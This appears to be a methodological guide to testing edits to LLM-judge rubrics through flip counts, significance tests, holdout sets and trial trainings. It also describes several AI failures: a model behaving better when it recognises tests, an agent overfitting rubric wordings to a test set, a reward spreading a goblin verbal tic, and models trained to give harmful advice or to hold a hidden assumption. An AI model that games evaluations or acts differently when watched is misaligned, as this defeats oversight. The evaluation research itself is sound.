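A judge can also ignore an edit that looks drastic. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria, by having a model reverse the meaning of the criteria. The conversations and answers stayed the same, so a judge that followed the text should have reversed every verdict. The judge reversed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by LLaMA. A few of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the researchers checked them by hand, but this could hardly explain such low rates.

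If reversing a criterion often leaves the verdict unchanged, a reviewer can't assume that adding "not" or "only" will affect a judge model as it would a person. An edit meant to fix a problem may leave it in place while the author believes it is solved.

Edits that "clarify the wording" need the same care. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made AI judges agree more often with one another, but not more often with people. A developer who ran three judges and saw them converge could mistake this for progress. The paper also describes earlier work in which representative examples and added context tended to bring automated graders closer to people, while greater complexity had the opposite effect. In another study it describes, concrete examples helped, but having a language model expand the criteria did harm. An agent that proposes six extra criteria to be thorough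 may be making the rubric worse.

*RIFT* (2026) gives reviewers the start of a catalog of faults. It sorts eight ways a rubric can fail into three groups, which it calls reliability, content validity and consequential failures. This helps reviewers judge a rubric as it stands, but to review an edit they also have to work out what changed and whom the change favors.

### A procedure for reading an edit

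The procedure below is a proposal. Parts of it draw on the evidence above, but no one has measured whether it helps rubric reviewers catch harmful edits.

The author first writes down which verdicts should change, in which direction, and which must stay the same. Each prediction has to be specific enough to turn out false, such as "An answer that ends with a recap should lose to the same answer without one." "Makes answers more focused" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. The author also guesses what share of all comparisons will flip. Even a poor guess is useful, because if the author expects 1% to flip and 9% do, the edit has done something the author didn't foresee.

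The reviewer reads the old and new text before seeing this statement and compares them on six points. A short list seems enough, because longer checklists gave code reviewers no measurable advantage over a simple instruction. The last column shows how each point appeared in Ding and colleagues' altered rubrics.

| Point | Question for the reviewer | In an altered rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which questions and answers does the line now cover? | Praise for evasive answers had no limit to harmful requests |
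| Priority | Which criterion wins when two conflict? | Six unranked qualities gave way to one "primary measure" |
| Defaults | What will the judge assume when the user hasn't said? | Users don't want an expanded explanation |
| Tie-breaking | Who wins if the answers are about equally good? | The more concise answer |
| Length | Does any line favor long or short answers, even indirectly? | A warning against favoring long answers, with none about short ones |
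| Examples | What else do the examples have in common? | The example of wordiness was "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" |

The example in the last row could lead a judge to penalize friendliness as well as padding. A reviewer should check the worked examples even if the edit doesn't change them, because an example written for the old wording may contradict the new wording.

Next, the reviewer writes test cases, each with a question and two answers. The answers should differ in only one respect, so that the cause is obvious if the judge's choice changes. For each case, the reviewer records which answer should win and which one the judge will probably choose under the new text. These go in separate columns because a case where they differ shows a possible fault in the edit before anyone runs the judge. Some cases should cover subjects unrelated to the edit.

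All of this has to happen before anyone sees results. A reviewer who knows that the judge now picks the shorter of two answers about drug doses can easily think of a reason why that might be right. The review system can save the predictions with a timestamp and a hash so that nobody can quietly revise them. A model can suggest more cases once the reviewer has finished.

### Working through a two-line edit

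Suppose Okafor is tired of a chatbot that ends every answer by repeating it and offering more help. The rubric gives up to 3 points for correctness, 2 for stating what is uncertain and 1 for brevity. Okafor proposes changing the third criterion and the rule for ties:

| | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 3 (0–1 point) | The answer is no longer than the question needs. | The answer gives what the user asked for, with no unrequested additions. |
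| Equal totals | Choose the answer that is more useful to the user. | Choose the shorter answer. |

Okafor's statement, which Lindqvist can't yet see, reads:

> After this edit, an answer with a closing recap or an offer of further help should now lose to the same answer without it. An answer with a safety warning must still beat the same answer without it. We expect 1% of verdicts to flip.

Lindqvist first checks what the edit covers. "Unrequested additions" includes recaps, but also warnings, corrections and helpful comparisons, since people rarely ask for any of these. The edit also changes the judge's default standard from what the question needed to what the user requested.

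Lindqvist works out from the scoring that the new rule for ties will matter often. Totals are whole numbers from 0 to 6, so two decent answers will often tie, and the rule will then decide the verdict on length alone. The points for each criterion are the same as before, but brevity now counts twice, once in the score and again in a tie. Lindqvist also finds a worked example in the judge prompt in which the winning answer includes a warning nobody asked for, so the judge might follow either the example or the new criterion.

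Lindqvist then writes four test cases. In each, the second answer contains everything in the first plus the addition described.

| Question | What the second answer adds | Winner under the old text | Should win | Predicted winner under the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I reset my router? | A recap of the steps | Second | First | First |
| How do I get mold off a bathroom ceiling with bleach? | A warning never to mix bleach with ammonia | Second | Second | First |
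| What year did Thomas Jefferson sign the US Constitution? | The fact that Jefferson was in France and didn't sign it | Second | Second | Second, but unsure |
| Can you explain photosynthesis to my ten-year-old? | A comparison between a leaf and a kitchen | Second | Second | First |

The system now shows Okafor's statement. Okafor wanted the router case to change but promised that the mold case would not, and Lindqvist expects the mold case to flip. If both answers score the same on correctness and uncertainty, the second answer loses its brevity point because of the warning, and so loses by one point. If the judge decides that a warning is part of what the user asked for, the totals tie and the shorter answer still wins under the new rule for ties. Restoring the old criterion while keeping that rule would therefore not protect the warning.

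For the Jefferson question, the first answer would be just "1787." The year is right, but the answer accepts a false premise. A strict judge would take points off for correctness, and the second answer would win despite its length. A lenient judge would give both answers full marks, and the user would go on believing that Jefferson had signed. Lindqvist can't tell from the rubric how strict the judge will be. Okafor hadn't thought about the photosynthesis case, but agrees that a child would probably understand the second answer better.

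Okafor first tries to fix the criterion by writing "The answer has no recap and no offer of further help" and restoring the old rule for ties. Lindqvist goes through the six points again and notices that the scope is now too narrow. Any answer that rambled lost a point under the old criterion, but under this one an answer can ramble for a page and keep its point if it has no recap or offer of further help.

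They decide to keep the old criterion and add one sentence after it: "A recap or an offer of further help counts as unneeded unless the user asked for it." The router case should still change, but there's no longer an obvious reason for the other three to change. Lindqvist adds a fifth case, in which a user asks for a 12-step guide to filing a tax return and the second answer ends with a list of the deadlines mentioned along the way. Okafor thinks the list is useful, while Lindqvist thinks the judge will call it a recap. Rereading the sentence doesn't settle this, so they save both predictions and add the case to the set for the judge.

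## Testing an edit on the judge before training

Okafor and Lindqvist now have a sentence to add to the brevity criterion ("A recap or an offer of further help counts as unneeded unless the user asked for it") and five test cases, one of which they disagree about. Running the judge on those cases will show how it applies the sentence, and a run on a much larger set of ordinary answers will show how else the sentence affects its scoring.

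### The procedure

The test changes the rubric and keeps everything else the same.

1. Collect pairs of answers, save them with their questions, and give each pair a subject.
2. Run the judge on every pair with the old text, twice. The verdicts that differ between the two runs are noise.
3. Run the judge with the new text, using the same judge version, settings and order of answers.
4. Count the verdict flips between the old text and the new, and compare them with the number between the two old runs.
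5. Sort the flips by subject and by direction, such as toward the shorter answer or toward a refusal.
6. Read the flipped pairs, starting where they cluster.

Nobody has to say which answers are better until the last step, so the pairs can come from any subject, including subjects where the company has no human labels.

A judge with a fixed version and a temperature of zero can still change its verdicts between runs. People often skip the second run of the old text because they expect such a judge to repeat itself exactly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four of these judges ten times each on identical answers. Between runs, the most consistent judge changed 0.13% of its verdicts and the least consistent changed almost 10%. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5%, and on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, but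 its overall ranking of the models under test hardly moved. Verdicts change more at higher temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges at a temperature of 1.0 changed about 14% of their verdicts.

Lindqvist runs the tax-return case ten times under the new text, and the guide that ends with a list of deadlines loses seven times. Lindqvist's prediction that the judge would treat the list as a recap was mostly right. But a single run could easily have favored Okafor.

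The order of the answers has to stay fixed too. When *Reliability without Validity* (2026) swapped the two answers in a set of difficult comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 2% of its verdicts, GPT-5.4 changed 10.5% and GPT-4o-mini changed 38%. If the training run will show answers in both orders, the test should as well.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used almost the same procedure on judges that decide whether an AI agent acted safely. They rewrote the safety policy, measured the share of verdicts that changed, and subtracted the share that changed when they reran the original policy. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts after each rewrite that kept the meaning, but it also changed 6.8% on a rerun, so the average excess was 1.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.7% on a rerun, and its excess was 3.6 points.

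Some rewrites only moved the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front. Three annotators had agreed that these rewrites kept the meaning, but they still flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, showed no flips beyond the noise from this kind of rewrite. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32–71% of verdicts, and across all five judges, 515 of the 516 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe". A real change of standard therefore tends to flip more verdicts and to flip them mostly in one direction.

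Weng and colleagues found that adding version tags and audit dates to the policy flipped 2.5–10.5% of verdicts, so a template should remove a rubric's revision number before the judge sees it. One judge in their study also returned many replies that the program could not read. The excess was 7.6 points with these replies left out and 26.6 points with them counted as flips, so a test report should list unreadable replies separately.

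A test that finds no change may not be sensitive enough to detect one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, addresses this by measuring a known change. Kaplan was testing whether retraining alters a model's behavior, so the known change was a measured share of harmful advice in the training data. For a rubric, the tester can reverse one criterion and check that many verdicts flip. Some judges largely ignore reversed criteria, so almost any edit will look harmless when tested on them.

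### A 3% change that is mostly medical

The team runs the new sentence on 2,000 pairs, and 60 verdicts flip, or 3%. Okafor had predicted 1%, and the two runs of the old text differ on another 1%, so the total looks only slightly high. The breakdown by subject looks very different:

| Subject | Pairs | Changed when the old text ran twice | Flipped under the new text | Toward the shorter answer | Toward the longer answer |
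|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 700 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Programming | 600 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Travel and other | 600 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Medical | 100 | 1 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| **All** | **2,000** | **20** | **60** | **45** | **15** |

Half of the flips are in the medical pairs, which make up a twentieth of the set. The judge reversed 30% of its medical verdicts, and 25 of the 30 reversals favor the shorter answer. Lindqvist reads these pairs and finds that many of the longer answers end with a line such as "Call a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days." The judge counted these lines as offers of further help. Neither of them had thought of this when reading the sentence.

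Could 25 out of 30 be chance? If the text had no effect, nothing would distinguish the "old" run from the "new" one, so a flip toward the shorter answer would be exactly as likely as a flip toward the longer one. The *sign test* calculates how often 30 fair coin tosses would come out at least this lopsided:

p = 2 × [C(30,25) + C(30,26) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ = 2 × 174,437 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0003

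Here C(30,25) is the number of ways to choose 25 flips out of 30, and the 2 accounts for an equally lopsided result in the other direction. Such a split would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The test shows that the flips lean to one side, but not that the lean is harmful. An edit against recaps should favor some shorter answers, so someone still has to read the pairs.

The calculation also treats the 30 pairs as independent. If ten of them are variations on one question about a painkiller, they provide much less evidence than ten separate questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for the many questions that share a passage tripled the margin of error on one reading benchmark.

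A team that checks enough subsets of the data will find a lopsided one by chance. If it sorts the pairs into 20 subjects and checks each for a lean toward short answers and a lean toward refusals, it runs 40 tests. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, if the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125, and the p-value for the medical result is still well below that. Researchers don't always make a correction. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways to reduce bias in judges, reports seven such tests without one.

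Fresh pairs are more convincing than a corrected threshold. In Kaplan's preliminary run across seven aspects of behavior, the overall score did not move, but two aspects shifted clearly. Because Kaplan had singled out those two only after seeing the results, he wrote new questions for them and reported only the new results. Okafor's team should likewise collect another 100 medical pairs before treating 30% as a reliable estimate.

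### How many pairs are enough

The team needs about 300 pairs with no flipped verdicts to rule out a flip rate of 1% with 95% confidence, since the chance of seeing no flips at that rate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, *n* pairs with no flips rule out rates above 3/*n*, so 100 medical pairs with no flips would still leave open a flip rate of up to 3%.

This test works only if the judge is very consistent. A judge that changes 1% of its verdicts on a rerun will produce about three flips in 300 pairs whatever the edit does. The tester can remove some of this noise by running each text five times and comparing the majority verdicts, though verdicts on close pairs may still change between runs.

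Measuring accuracy takes more work because people have to label the answers. In the edited-rubric experiment by Ding and colleagues, agreement with human choices on real-world questions fell from 61.9% to 52.4%. To detect a fall of that size, a team that tests each rubric on a different sample needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.619 × 0.381 + 0.524 × 0.476) / 0.095² ≈ 420

labeled cases for each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% *power*, meaning that the test will detect a real fall of this size four times in five. The denominator is the square of the difference, so small differences are expensive. Detecting a fall of two points from 61.9% would take about 9,300 cases per version.

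The test needs far fewer cases if both versions judge the same ones rather than different ones, because a case that is hard under one rubric is usually hard under the other, so the difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives about 170 cases if one version is right and the other wrong on 20% of them.

If the judge can only answer A or B, people need to label only the flipped pairs, not all 170. An unchanged verdict is equally right or wrong under both texts, so it doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. Okafor's team would need labels for 60 of the 2,000 pairs. The labelers shouldn't know which text produced which answer. If clinicians agree with the old verdict on 24 of the 30 medical flips and with the new one on six, accuracy on the 100 medical pairs has fallen by 18 points.

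The standard test for this kind of comparison is *McNemar's test*, which applies the sign test to the cases that only one version gets right. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) used it to compare judge prompts on the same answers. The improvement came from matching the prompt's criterion to the human labels, and making the prompt more elaborate produced no comparable improvement.

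### Safeguards that looked in the wrong place

These calculations apply only if the test set contains the kind of question the edit affects. Without its medical pairs, the invented test would have shown a flip rate of 1.6%, barely above the noise. Adding more household questions would have made the team more confident in that misleading result.

Ding and colleagues tested three common safeguards against rubrics that pass a benchmark but do badly on a different target domain. They first added two or four worked examples to the judge prompt, showing correct verdicts but using no cases from the target domain. They then took a majority vote among three judges from different developers. Finally, they accepted a rubric only if it also held up on a second benchmark. The table gives the accuracy that the judge still lost on the target, in percentage points:

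| Benchmark and target | No safeguard | Examples | Three-judge vote | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, then real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| UltraFeedback, then creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, then RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Anthropic's hh-rlhf, then PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The examples did little here, and with another judge, Gemma-3-27B, two examples lowered accuracy on real-world questions from 58.3% to 51.2%. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but all three judges followed the same altered rubric, so they tended to make the same ones. The second benchmark helped more than the examples or voting, roughly halving the loss on both helpfulness targets.

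A second benchmark adds little protection if it misses the same problems as the first. On RMB, the second benchmark made no difference, and the judge's accuracy on it rose from 86.9% to 89.2% under the altered rubric. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, accuracy on the second benchmark rose by almost 12 points while accuracy on the target fell by 19. The rubrics in this experiment had moved toward refusal, which would raise accuracy on a benchmark where the safer answer is usually the refusal.

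Counting flips on the target domain would have revealed much more. A loss of 27.9 points on 1,000 pairs means that at least 279 verdicts changed, so a random sample of 50 pairs would have shown about 14 flips or more, with no labels needed. The researchers assumed that the developer couldn't check the target domain. A developer about to produce training labels can check it, because it already has the questions the judge will see and can get answers to them from a recent checkpoint.

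A random sample of those questions would include too few from rare subjects. If medical questions make up 0.5% of a million comparisons, the edit could affect 5,000 labels, but a random sample of 2,000 pairs would include only about ten of them. The tester should draw at least 100 pairs from each subject where a bad answer could hurt someone, then weight the results by each subject's share of all comparisons to estimate how many labels will change overall. Some pairs should also come from past incidents and the reviewers' own test cases. People still have to think of the risky subjects themselves, because a sample-size formula can't identify them.

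### Removing one line at a time

A narrow set of tests can keep giving reassuring results for weeks, as happened with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. While preparing the agent for Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt. The limit was 25 words for text between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a program) and 100 words for final responses unless the task required more. Anthropic says that several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and it released the change with the new model on April 16, 2026.

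After users complained about quality, engineers ran line-by-line ablations with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limit had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the original evaluations were too narrow to detect the drop. They may also have been too small, since Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions under typical assumptions.

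Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and still tests the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Any change that might make the model less capable gets a longer trial period and a gradual release. The length limit was in a deployment prompt, so no model needed retraining.

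The same kind of ablation works on a rubric. The tester deletes one line, runs the judge on the usual pairs, and counts how many verdicts flip. Testing each line of a 12-line rubric on 2,000 pairs takes 24,000 comparisons, plus the runs with the full text. If deleting a line flips no verdicts, the line may be useless, or it may apply only to questions that the test set lacks, so the tester should try it on suitable questions before anyone removes it permanently.

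Removing single lines can miss effects that depend on a combination. Anthropic says that the length limit did its damage together with other prompt changes. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured this directly by giving models 164 programming problems under every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. They added up the separate effects of each instruction and compared the total with what happened when all three were present:

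interaction = actual score − (baseline + effect of format + effect of persona + effect of urgency)

Combinations lowered the scores of GPT-4o and its smaller version by 3 to 12 points more than the separate effects predicted. The GPT-4.1 models mostly did not show this extra drop. The experiment tested models that write code, and judges may respond differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that lines that are harmless separately are also harmless together.

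Two lines can also hide each other's effects. If both are instructions to be brief, deleting one may change little because the other still applies. InfoQ mentions a user who still found instructions to be "short and concise" in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced the removal.

Keeping or removing each line of a 12-line rubric gives 4,096 possible versions, far too many to test. Okafor's team can vary only the three parts that bear on the same question: the new sentence, the existing brevity criterion, and the worked example in which the winning answer includes an unrequested warning. That makes eight versions. If the medical flips disappear in the versions without the brevity criterion, the new sentence does harm only because the judge can deduct points under that criterion.

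### Who should hold the test pairs

After seeing the 30 medical flips, Okafor might add the exception "Advice to call a doctor does not count as an offer of further help." The medical pairs would then pass, but an answer about a smell of gas that ends with "Call the gas company from outside" could still lose, because the exception fits the examples Okafor saw rather than the general problem. Okafor would have made this mistake honestly, but a malicious author with the same pairs could write exceptions for only the subjects in the test and leave the harm everywhere else.

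This effect can be large. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), giving an automatic prompt-rewriting program feedback that included the test examples raised its accuracy from 73.4% to 95.3%.

An author can fit an edit to a hidden test set by seeing only the scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this kind of overfitting with 10,000 test cases whose labels were random, so that no method could do better than 50%. They selected features that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and the test set, and combined 500 of them. The resulting classifier scored above 63% on the test set but did no better than guessing on new data. Similarly, if an agent submits 200 wordings of a rubric and keeps the one that scores best, that score can mislead the agent's developers about how good the rubric is.

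The remedy Dwork and colleagues propose is to reveal very little. Their program compares a result on the analyst's own data with the result on the hidden set. If the two are close, it says only that, and otherwise it gives a figure with random noise added. A company could do something simpler and divide its pairs into three sets:

| Set | Who can see the pairs | What the author learns |
|---|---|---|
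| Open | Everyone, including the author | Every verdict |
| Closed | A tester outside the author's team | Pass or fail, and which subjects failed |
| Reserve | The same tester, who uses it once before a major training run | Pass or fail |

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) supports this separation. It argues that whatever proposes changes should not get unrestricted feedback from the data used to check them, and recommends a final untouched dataset once people have started using the monitoring results in development.

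Held-back cases matter most when the set used to develop a prompt is small. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an attempt to improve prompts for judging AI-written clinical notes. New prompts gained five to seven points on 20 consultations, but the gain didn't appear on 47 held-back ones. One prompt had won on eight cases and lost on three, but by the sign test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 23% of the time. The researchers had decided in advance to release a prompt only if it did better on the held-back cases, so they released none of these prompts.

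Okafor will reasonably ask to see the medical pairs, since it's hard to fix a sentence without knowing what went wrong. The tester can share them, move them permanently to the open set, and replace them with new medical pairs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends refreshing test cases periodically anyway. The tester should also limit how many times an edit can be resubmitted and record the number of attempts next to the final result, because a pass on the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass on the fortieth.

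The closed set needs the same protection as the rubric. An AI agent with permission to edit rubrics shouldn't be able to read the pairs, and removing a pair should require two people, since someone who wanted the new sentence to pass could delete the medical questions. People should also label some of the pairs in each new set so that the tester isn't relying only on the judge's verdicts. A judge that treats every warning as padding will do so as consistently on new pairs as on old ones.

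## Running a trial training to see what an edit teaches

Suppose Okafor and Lindqvist try to protect the medical warnings by adding another sentence to the brevity criterion: "Telling the user when to contact someone else does not count as an offer of further help." The new wording passes a test on fresh medical pairs. But those pairs contain only answers from an existing checkpoint, and a policy in training moves toward whatever scores well, including kinds of answers that were rare in the test.

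A formula gives an idea of how far it can move. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and suppose some feature, such as a stock phrase, adds Δ to the score of any answer that contains it. If training continues until it reaches the best balance between score and penalty, then

new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

Suppose the phrase occurs in one answer in 10,000, the judge scores answers containing it 0.3 higher, and β is 0.05. The odds of the phrase appearing then rise by a factor of e⁶, or about 403, and it ends up in about 4% of answers. A test set of 2,000 pairs contains 4,000 answers, and at the original rate there's a two-in-three chance that none of them includes the phrase. Real runs usually stop before the phrase becomes this common, and a judge's preference for a phrase depends on the context, but even a small part of a 400-fold increase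 could matter.

### How the goblins spread

A policy can also carry a rewarded habit into situations where nobody rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case. ChatGPT used to offer a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt specified a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI trained its models for this personality with a reward that favored nerdy answers. Nobody at the company realized that the reward gave particularly high scores to metaphors about creatures.

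After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

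A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time the company found that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen Nerdy. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the ratio between the two rates:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

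ChatGPT's Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its prompt included an instruction to be playful, so some of this difference would have existed without any special training.

The researchers looked for a cause in training by using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. A team that checked only one of those datasets, picked at random, would have had about a one-in-four chance of missing the preference.

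OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions with the prompt rose during training, mentions without it started lower and rose by nearly the same proportion.

The habit then spread into later training because developers reuse some of a model's outputs in *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

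OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request appeared twice.

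OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a written rubric, but a rubric that asked for playful language could easily have had the same effect. OpenAI was also lucky that the habit involved an unusual word, which users noticed and engineers could count. If a reward had taught the model to leave out warnings, engineers would have had no odd word to search for.

### Setting up the comparison

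A trial training of Okafor's edit needs two groups of small policies, one trained under the old text and one under the new. Both groups start from the same checkpoint and use the same questions, judge, settings and number of steps. If the policies will write new answers during the full run, they must also do so in the trial, because a trial on saved answers would leave out the policies' search for answers that score high.

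A faster training method can still help narrow down the options. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report on Anthropic's safety training, most of the experiments on alignment data used supervised fine-tuning because it was faster to repeat. The team reports similar effects from using the same prompt sets in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. Okafor could therefore compare ten wordings by fine-tuning and save reinforcement learning for the best two.

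The trained policies then answer questions they did not see in training. Some questions should come from the intended domain, such as requests for instructions, where the chatbot tends to add a recap. Others should come from nearby subjects where a longer answer may matter, such as medicine and household safety. A third group should have no obvious connection with the edit, such as poetry, programming and requests the model should refuse. If a reward applies only under a certain system prompt, the team should ask the same questions with and without that prompt, since that comparison revealed how the goblins had spread.

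Okafor and Lindqvist again record their predictions first: fewer recaps in the first group and no change in the other two.

A single round of training would not reproduce the feedback loop that led GPT-5.5 to mention goblins. If the company plans to train on a model's answers, it can fine-tune a second small policy on answers from the first and measure the habit again. A habit that rises from 1% of answers in the first policy to 3% in the second deserves more attention than one that stays at 1%.

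### Why one pair of runs can mislead

A *random seed* is a number that determines the chance events in a training run, such as the order of the questions and the words the policy samples. Two runs with the same text but different seeds produce different policies. If one policy is trained under the old text and another under the new, a difference between them may therefore be due to chance rather than the edit.

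Suppose the team trains five policies under each text and asks every policy 1,000 medical questions. This invented table gives the share of answers that tell the user when to see a doctor:

| Seed | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 61% |
| 2 | 64% | 69% |
| 3 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 68% | 66% |
| 5 | 71% | 56% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **62%** |

If the team had used only seed 2, it would have concluded that the edit increased this advice by five points. The increase would even have been statistically significant in a standard test on the 1,000 answers from each policy, with a p-value of about 0.02. Such a test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in training, so asking 10,000 questions would only have made the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

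With all five seeds, the advice falls by eight points on average. The variance between runs, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 17.5 under the old text and 29.5 under the new, so the standard error of the difference is

√(17.5/5 + 29.5/5) ≈ 3.1 points

That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15 points. The edit probably reduced the advice, even though the judge no longer penalized it. Perhaps the advice usually came at the end, and the policies learned to stop once they had answered the question.

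Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of five points, detecting an eight-point effect 80% of the time takes about six runs per text, while detecting a two-point effect takes about 98. These runs can be short. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tested ways to correct a model's faults by training it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. At that length, the ten runs in the table would take five processor-hours, and the 196 runs for a two-point effect would take 98 processor-hours.

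Published experiments often use only a few seeds. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) averaged their main results over four seeds but used only one when they varied the amount of training data.

### Looking for differences that nobody predicted

Okafor and Lindqvist counted recaps and medical advice because they had thought of them beforehand, but few people would have thought to count mentions of goblins. *Model diffing* is a family of methods for finding differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for.

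Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two models using only their answers. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations. Another model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions. A model then summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables", and a judge checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

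The method worked well on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It detected that the newer version was more likely to present information in tables, a change Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The team also tested a model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The method detected that this model gave harmful advice, although it did so on only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17 of the 500. It also detected that the model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 before training.

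The method failed on a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. The method detected side effects of the training, such as shorter answers, but missed the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out, and even on suitable prompts it appeared rarely and inconsistently. A rubric trial that used only general conversations could miss a learned political bias for the same reason.

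Developers can also look inside their own models. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares these scores in two models and picks out changes due to fine-tuning, even on text unrelated to the behavior it taught. The method could also separate two topics that a model had learned. It might have shown that "goblin" was becoming more likely before the word appeared often enough for users to notice. But when Kempf and colleagues tried a related comparison, they mostly found changes in formatting, so these methods may be better at finding a favored word than a change in judgment.

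Other methods compare the internal activity of two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this to models with different designs, which could help when a company changes its base model between the trial and the full run. In an ordinary trial, both groups start from the same checkpoint, so the simpler methods are enough.

Any automatic search will also find differences due to chance. The team can measure how many by running the same search on two policies trained under the old text with different seeds. If the search finds that one of these policies writes more lists than the other, a similar finding for a policy trained under the new text is weak evidence against the edit.

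Comparing released models is less informative, because many things change between them. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyzed 300,000 conversations and placed several Claude models on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigor. Anthropic notes that each model reflects a slightly different approach to character training and many other decisions, so a difference between two models can't be attributed to one line of a constitution. A trial could use the same scales to compare policies that differ only in that line.

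Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, the rate was about 8%. Trial questions should therefore resemble ordinary use as closely as possible. A small policy may be worse than a large one at recognizing tests, so a small trial might not reveal this problem.

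### Tracing a difference to its cause

Once the team finds a difference, it can use OpenAI's method to look for the reward that caused it. For Okafor's edit, the team would collect training answers to the same medical question and compare the average scores, under each criterion, of answers that advise seeing a doctor and answers that don't. If answers with the advice score lower on brevity, the judge is still penalizing the advice. If the two groups score the same, the policy has probably learned a broader habit of stopping early.

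This comparison can mislead if the answers with advice are also longer or less accurate. The team can check by deleting only the advice from some answers and running the judge again.

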